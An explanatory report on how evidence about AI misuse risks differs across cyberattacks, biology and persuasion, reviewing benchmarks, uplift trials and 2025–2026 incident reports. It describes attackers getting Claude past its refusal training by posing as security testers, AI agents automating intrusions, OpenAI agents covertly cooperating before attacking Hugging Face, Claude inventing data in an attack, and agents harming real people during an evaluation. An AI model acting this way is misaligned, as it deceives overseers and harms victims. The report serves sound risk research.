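# Why the evidence differs for AI risks in biology, cyberattacks and persuasion

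## Three risks and the kinds of evidence behind them

Governments and AI companies speak of "misuse" of artificial intelligence (AI) when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Official lists of misuse risks often group together help with building biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the persuasion or manipulation of large numbers of people. The AI systems involved are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. One model can have all these abilities, which is a practical reason to list the risks together, but the research on them has much less in common.

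The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, shows the difference. It is a survey of the science, and it grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that criminal groups and attackers associated with states "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations". On biology, they report on AI developers rather than attackers. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. On manipulation, they write that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written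 content in experiments, while real-world use is "documented but not yet widespread".

Each of these statements is weaker than a quick reading suggests. Attackers use AI, but according to the chapter on cyberattacks, nobody can yet tell whether this has increased the overall scale or severity of attacks. The biology sentence means only that danger has not been ruled out; OpenAI called its own safeguards a "precautionary approach" and cited a lack of "definitive evidence". The judgement on manipulation rests partly on missing data. One figure behind it is that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated, but that figure counts only AI content that someone recognised.

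The cyber chapter is also dated. It reports no known attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, but in July 2026 AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little human oversight) from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes.

### From capability to harm

An AI model increases harm only if four conditions hold. The model must have a relevant capability, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. That capability must give somebody uplift, meaning they achieve more with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Somebody who intends harm must then try to use the model, and the attempt must succeed.

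Any step in the chain can fail. A model may contain a great deal of information about virology, yet a novice using it may still be unable to do the laboratory work. A novice who has learned the technique may fail to obtain the equipment or regulated materials, which some experts consider serious barriers. Evidence of a later step also doesn't establish an earlier one. A hacker who has a model write code he could have written himself has attempted an attack with AI, but may have gained very little from it.

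Benchmarks, at the capability end, are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model, with no real attack and usually no human user. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, so it is useful for comparison and early warning. But it doesn't show what a person would achieve with the model's answers. The score can also be too high if the questions were in the model's training data, or too low if the testers prompt the model badly. Results also depend on which tasks are chosen. In 2025 one AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a hacking contest at high-school level, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals.

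To find out whether people gain anything from AI, researchers run uplift trials, which randomly give some participants access to AI and compare their performance with that of the rest. These trials take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After manual vetting, the researchers had 527 usable red teams of non-experts, who played the part of an attacker. They divided the teams among the four weapon types and three experimental groups.

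A well-run trial can show the causal effect for its own participants, task and model, but not whether a real attacker would attempt an attack. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people experienced in uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. One researcher stressed that a trial can cover only one or a few routes to a weapon, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

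Persuasion research relies heavily on survey experiments, which are randomised experiments on recruited people who know they are in a study and report their own views. These experiments measure the people an AI system is trying to persuade, rather than the people using it to persuade others. In one experiment with 1,242 people, participants' beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they interacted with an AI system and by 9 points after they interacted with another human. This is good evidence that AI can shift stated beliefs, and can do so more than an ordinary person, but it is much weaker evidence about elections. Outside a study, wrong beliefs have more serious consequences and rival messages compete for attention. Experimenters also ensure that participants see the content, whereas getting people to look at it often costs a propagandist more than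 writing it.

A field experiment randomises people in their ordinary setting and ideally measures what they do. A campaign could, for example, send AI-written letters to a random half of a voter list and staff-written letters to the other half, then compare turnout. The result would be far more realistic, though it would still come from one campaign in one place. Ethical concerns make it difficult to study manipulation this way, and nobody could run the equivalent experiment with a dangerous pathogen. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw an underused opportunity in phased product launches, where a company gives a new tool to some customers earlier than others for reasons unrelated to who they are.

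Further along the chain, the evidence comes from incidents, which are recorded real events in which somebody used an AI system in an attack or an attempted one. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. A single well-documented case proves that such use occurs, but it doesn't show how often, or whether the same attackers would have broken in without AI.

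That case became public through a threat-intelligence report, in which a company or agency describes hostile activity it has observed, usually without releasing the raw data. Outsiders have to trust the company's account of who did what. An AI company also sees only what happens on its own service, and attackers can avoid monitoring by any provider if they download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. These reports can still contain useful negative findings. When AI providers investigated influence operations that had used their models, they found little evidence that people widely shared the content.

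A trend series repeats the same measurement over time and can cover any link in the chain from capability to harm. Successive models' scores track capability, while monthly counts of attacks track attempts or harm. A rise in the series does not show what caused it. Bengio and colleagues quote figures showing that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but they judge that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and related attacks was limited and probably secondary to other factors. A count can also rise because defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

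### The counterfactual and the two kinds of validity

Every claim about uplift compares what a person achieved with AI to what the same person would have achieved without it while pursuing the same aim. Researchers call the unobserved case the counterfactual. In a trial, the control group stands in for it. An incident has no control group, so analysts have to argue about what the attackers could have done with older tools.

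Even a trial's result depends on what the control group may use. One researcher reminded Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had automatic code completion before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so Copilot's measured benefit depends on whether the control group has code completion. In a persuasion experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written political propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, and real covert propaganda written by humans raised it by 23. The AI text had a large effect compared with no message, but it was no more persuasive than the human propaganda, so any advantage would have to come from lower cost or greater volume.

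The baseline for comparison also changes over time. If researchers give the control group last year's AI tools, they measure only the change since then, and several small changes can add up to a large one that no single study detects. The meaning of "uplift" varies too. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the term for differences between model versions, while other organisations use it for differences in human performance.

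A study's internal validity is the degree to which AI access, and nothing else, explains the difference between its groups. Its external validity is the degree to which its result holds outside the test. Controlled experiments tend to have strong internal validity and weak external validity. Incidents are as realistic as evidence can be, but they seldom isolate what the AI contributed.

Trials of AI have an unusual problem with internal validity, because the treatment is freely available. A patient in the control group of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, but a participant restricted to web searches can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so even participants who follow the rules may get some help from AI. Any AI use in the control group makes the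 groups more alike, which will usually make AI look less useful than it is. A company may also update the model in the middle of a three-month study without telling the researchers, who then no longer know which system they have tested.

These studies have limited external validity because their participants are students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. Laws and treaties restrict realistic tasks, so biology researchers often use harmless ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to argue that success at these carries over to dangerous ones. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. A complete beginner may gain little from a model today but much more after six months of practice. Longer and more realistic studies would help with several of these problems, but they would also give the control group more time to cheat and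 participants more time to exchange tips.

Sample size is a separate limit. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a statistically insignificant result from one is not evidence that the effect is absent. This matters most in biology, where a company may want a trial to rule out the possibility that its model helps users.

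### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide while these gaps remain. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* for the United Nations in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

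Waiting for more evidence would help more in some fields than in others. Cyberattacks are frequent, so each month adds cases. In biology, the incident that would settle the argument is the one regulators want to prevent. In persuasion, more time helps only if somebody measures what people do. The evidence can also be biased from the start. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists several sources of bias, including selective disclosure and the differences between harms that are easy and hard to measure and between harms with and without precedent.

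Bengio and colleagues had the following evidence for each of the three fields at the end of 2025. A few cases of suspicious AI use in biology have been published since then.

| Kind of evidence | Link in the chain | Cyberattacks | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Capability | Many; scores rising | Many; near or above expert level | None described |
| Uplift trial | Uplift | None described | A few; mixed results | Survey experiments with a human comparison come closest |
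| Survey experiment | Effect on stated beliefs | Not applicable | Not applicable | Many; the largest with tens of thousands of people |
| Field experiment | Effect on behaviour | None described | None described | Very little |
| Incident | Attempted use, sometimes harm | Many | None described | Documented attempts |
| Threat-intelligence report | Attempted use | Many | None described | Several; little sign of wide sharing |
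| Trend series | Any link | Model scores and attack counts | Model scores; no attack counts | No systematic counts of real-world use |

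## AI-assisted cyberattacks recorded in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of an intrusion. Anthropic labelled the campaign GTG-1002 and believes it was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Over the following year, Google and several European government agencies reported further attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. Each organisation could see only part of the activity, and they counted different things, so adding their figures together would not give a meaningful total.

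### The GTG-1002 campaign

The main account of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

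The attackers built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands on a computer. A person chose the target. The program then split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, and passed them to several copies of the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences.

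From there the model surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from surveying a system to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to get further inside, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the model spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and the operator needed 5 to 20 minutes to review the results.

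Anthropic derived its figure of 80 to 90% from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign carried out several operations per second, which is faster than any person works and is therefore strong evidence that software was driving the model. The percentage is less certain because it depends on the unit counted, which Anthropic doesn't give. The human share might be close to zero if measured in commands, but the few decisions people made determined what happened to the victims. It is also unclear whether the total includes the work of building the software.

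Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security experts outside the company had doubts about the report, mostly because Anthropic had left out technical data. The report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file signatures that other defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. Outsiders could not confirm the intrusions from the report or check whether the same group had been in their own networks. The attackers had relied overwhelmingly on free security tools, so it was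 unclear how much was new. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it ends the report by advising security teams to use AI for defence, which it sells.

Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for AI companies, is more accepting in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. It sees the campaign as confirmation of what many practitioners had expected. It treats the use of ordinary tools as part of the finding, which is that a general-purpose model could take over much of an advanced team's work without exotic malware.

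Anthropic could directly see the instructions the attackers sent to its service, the actions the model took and the timing of both. These records are good evidence that somebody used Claude to attack real organisations and that the model carried out most of the steps. The evidence about who the attackers were is weaker, and there is almost none about uplift, because the report has no comparison with a human team. State-backed groups were stealing data from companies and governments long before AI agents existed, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the 30 organisations this group would have broken into without Claude.

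### Banned accounts and selected cases

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a broader sample from the same company in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. It consisted of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

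The accounts mostly used the model to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds of them (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. On a risk score that Guru and colleagues devised, those 54 averaged 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and some low-risk accounts used more. It differed from them because its operators had built a program that linked the steps together.

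The score adds three components: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added them rather than multiplying them so that an account can still score highly if, for example, its user has built working malware but has no known victim. The score measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

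The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The selection of accounts could also explain some of it. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify their techniques, and Guru and colleagues don't give the size of the full set. If investigators documented serious cases more thoroughly in the second half, the share would have risen even if attackers hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a selected sample of one company's banned accounts can't establish that.

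Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) again describes individual operations, this time ones that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They span seven areas of harm and include a few cases of suspicious biological research. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical. It published indicators of compromise for several of them, which addresses part of the criticism of its 2025 report.

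One case involves a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. People intervened mainly to refine these automated processes.

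Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, so the figure includes some that the group may only have studied. In confirmed thefts, the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Part of the case also has outside support, because Microsoft had published its own findings in July 2026 on a method that the group used against hotel guests.

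Anthropic defines uplift in this report as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. Its argument about the Russian group is mainly about speed. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forced the attackers to build new tools. If AI agents can rebuild those tools faster than defenders can recognise them, the burden shifts to the defenders. This is plausible, but Anthropic qualifies it with "at least in theory" and doesn't estimate what the group would have stolen with its older methods. If the group is Midnight Blizzard, those methods were already very good. Western governments blame the same hackers for the 2020 SolarWinds breach, which reached several US government departments.

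The claim of uplift is stronger where the attackers had fewer resources. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. The activist ran the operation for a month on stolen access to AI models. In another case, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic judges that operations like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

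That is an informed opinion from investigators who saw the activity, but they had no similar attackers working without AI for comparison. Not all of the people involved were beginners. In a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations, Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

### Attacks that defenders and victims reported

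In the autumn of 2026, much of the new evidence came from people who investigate or suffer attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found and named "exploit_agent". Without human involvement, the system compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers what the flaw was, writes code to exploit it and launches the attack. Google believes this is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, but hackers built exploit_agent specifically to carry out attacks.

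Google's analysts had the operation's code and data about its victims from a server the attackers used. The data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The attribution to Russian speakers is based on comments in the code, and Google did not name a group or a state. Otto gives no number of victims and no success rate, so the case shows that full automation is possible but not how well it works. Other evidence in the same report suggests that much automated work fails. After developers fixed two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work and were probably written by AI.

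The clearest count comes from Switzerland, where the director of the national cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents in late November, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded but did not cause major disruption.

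Four out of five can't be taken as the attackers' success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The same agents may have tried and failed to break into thousands of other Swiss systems. In its first notice, two days earlier, the agency said the attackers had succeeded in every case known at that point, and it has not explained the change. It also found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but this doesn't show how many attacks took place.

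The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack against itself on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), but made it public only on 19 November, after press reports. A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it or assess the scale of the attack. The EU had never before reported an attack with an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

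Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cites reporting by Politico that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool used in the attack as ARTEX, a free AI hacking platform. The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. At first the Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reports that the Commission later discovered the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its online training site.

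Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the broadest claim. Its post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents to the agency. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives the details but no number of attacks, either since September or for the months before. The agency is well placed to notice a change because it handles serious incidents across the country, but better detection could account for some of the rise, since AI agents are noisy and easy to spot at present.

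In the same week, Italy's incident response team described cases it had observed first-hand, in which AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The British, Swiss and Italian agencies all describe the same type of tool and much the same behaviour. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the reports as one company's marketing, a reasonable worry when GTG-1002 was the only case of its kind.

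### Old weaknesses and the missing comparison

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the AI tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The agents found passwords that programmers had left in published code, systems that required no password, and carelessly configured services. According to the NCSC, standard security practice would prevent nearly all of this activity.

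Yet Martin also quotes the agency as referring to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if uplift includes the number of attacks a person can carry out. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from each failure immediately and cost little to run. Suppose a criminal can check 100 networks a week by hand and finds one he can break into. With AI agents, he checks 1,000 and finds ten. A skilled person could have carried out each of those break-ins without AI, but there are nine more victims each week.

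That arithmetic is correct only if nobody else would have found the other nine. If rival criminals would have broken into them anyway, the agents changed who committed the crime and perhaps how soon, but not the number of victims. An incident report has no control group, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities, and none of the main accounts includes an estimate of how much harm there would have been without AI. They also don't establish whether any of the attacks would meet California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk.

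| Source | Who observed the activity | What they counted | Denominator | Harm without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, GTG-1002 | Anthropic, on its own service | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions | One campaign; total unknown | No estimate |
| Guru and colleagues | Anthropic, on its own service | 832 banned accounts | A larger set of banned accounts, size not given | No estimate; the risk score includes the model's contribution |
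| Anthropic, Russian case | Anthropic, with partial support from Microsoft | More than 20 targeted organisations | One case, chosen as notable | Argument about speed, no figure |
| Otto, on Google | Google's analysts, from the attackers' code and server | One automated operation | Unknown | No estimate |
| The Hacker News, on Switzerland | Victims who reported to the national agency | Five attacks, four successful | Voluntary reports only | No estimate |
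| Xinhua, on the European Commission | The Commission, as victim | One attack | One victim | No estimate |
| Martin, on the NCSC | The NCSC, from reported incidents | A "marked rise", no number | None given | "Uplift in capability", no figure |

Counts of all attacks, with or without AI, give an indirect check. If AI were adding many serious attacks, the total should rise. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. The number of nationally significant incidents the year before was 89. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes the agency's chief executive as saying in spring 2026 that the rate of such incidents was still about four a week and had been relatively steady since the previous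 October. Anthropic was banning more and more worrying accounts during those same months, so the growth in AI use did not produce an obvious jump in Britain's most serious incidents. But these figures predate the rise since September, and many AI-assisted attacks may be too small to count as nationally significant.

A second series, by contrast, shows an increase. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count covers all attackers, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase is due to AI. It also doesn't measure exploit_agent's main method, which is to use flaws that the maker has already fixed.

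There is evidence that AI also helps attackers find new flaws. Anthropic reports that one of the automated processes the Chinese-speaking group ran with Claude produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. The NCSC's finding covers the incidents that British organisations reported in the autumn of 2026, and does not show the limit of what attackers can do with AI. Espionage groups have good reasons to keep a new flaw secret and use it sparingly, so attacks that rely on one would be the least likely to appear in a national agency's reports.

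Researchers could partly settle this with an uplift trial. They would give an AI agent to a random half of a group of professional security testers, then compare how many in each half break into the same practice network and how long they take. Unlike participants in a biology trial, the testers could legally and safely carry out the dangerous task itself on a closed network.

### Whether the tests gave warning

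The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps one of the longest-running trend series on AI cyber ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this ability by "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the estimated time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

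In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two models it reported on in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends. They solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead they are. Only six tasks take humans eight hours or longer, and for most tasks experts guessed the human time rather than measuring it. The institute also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do.

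AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into or take over. The early ones were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results on the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run.

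Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get from them.

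These tests gave little warning of the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 about two weeks after it detected the campaign, so the attackers were using an earlier model, presumably with a time horizon shorter than 16 minutes. Yet they had it working for hours at a stretch. A model has to succeed four times out of five to pass the test, but the attackers could accept failure against most of their 30 targets. They also had people to catch the model's errors and had built a program that kept track of the work between sessions.

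The tests were a better guide to the attacks of autumn 2026, at least to their timing. After the April results, AISI warned that British organisations would face tangible risks in the coming months, and the NCSC dates the marked rise it reported from September. But the known attackers were not using the models that prompted the warning. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Mythos-class models up to August, only of its less capable models. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to free attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

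Tests of open-weight models are more relevant to that explanation. In a summer 2026 comparison, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on its shorter cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. For these tasks, anyone could download in June roughly the capability that only a leading company had offered four months earlier. The rise in attacks came about three months later. This fits the idea that capability spread from closed models to open ones and then to attackers, but it is a single sequence of events, and the new frameworks alone might have caused the rise.

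The best forecast came from an earlier NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027, not from a test. The NCSC predicted that AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and that attacks on systems without the latest security fixes would increase. The British and Swiss agencies later described something close to this. The NCSC also expected the most significant development to be AI's help in finding and exploiting flaws, and Google's exploit_agent is an early example.

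AISI's own series has a gap in September 2026, when the NCSC began to see more attacks. In August, the institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. The Zero Energy results came after the attacks had started, and no published case involves a model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did there.

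## Two trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Cyber researchers can study recorded intrusions, but biology has no equivalent. Until Anthropic published a few cases of suspicious research in September 2026, nearly all the public evidence on biology came from benchmarks and experiments. Two experiments published in February 2026 seemed to contradict each other. In one, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete a series of laboratory tasks. In the other, novices with AI answered hard biology questions far more accurately than those without it.

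Both teams wanted to know how much benchmark scores mean in practice. The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, including dual-use research, which can be used for harm as well as good. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick every correct one. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes the VCT as a step towards laboratory work.

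OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on this test in early 2025. In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial explains that such scores changed the debate because companies could no longer point to models scoring below experts as a reason to think the risk was low.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and left them to work things out for themselves. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.)

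An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The trial had five tasks. Three of them, which the researchers called the core sequence, were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was harmless and no task used the product of another. The other two were measuring out small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.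 They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the full analysis plan before they found out who had been in which group. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them, so the people scoring them could not tell which came from participants with AI. After the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production because they had supplied too little material for the original one to be realistic. They still didn't know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

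Active Site also largely kept control participants from using AI. It blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, on the devices and the network. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759. In other words, if AI made no difference at all, chance would still give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

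| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. More of the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner on average, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). But excluding people after randomisation can make the groups less alike, and Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

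### What the numbers rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the comparison is imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an approximate 95% interval from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better. This simple formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a more suitable method and got an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better.

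Doubling the internet group's success rate would take an increase of 6.6 points, which is just inside the trial's interval for the difference between the groups. The interval for the ratio of the two rates is also wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group would have been ahead if two more people in it had finished.

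The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At rates this low, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance of success.)

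Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible size of the effect. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, even though the AI group had done slightly worse on it, because the model also uses results from the other tasks. That is reasonable only if how much AI helps with, say, growing cells is evidence of how much it helps with the whole sequence. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

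The researchers then looked at how far each person got, including those who never finished. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. At 81%, there is still almost a one-in-five chance that AI made no difference or did harm. The results for the 21 steps are also not independent, since someone who starts a task sooner is likely to be ahead at several later steps. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

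### How the forecasts compared

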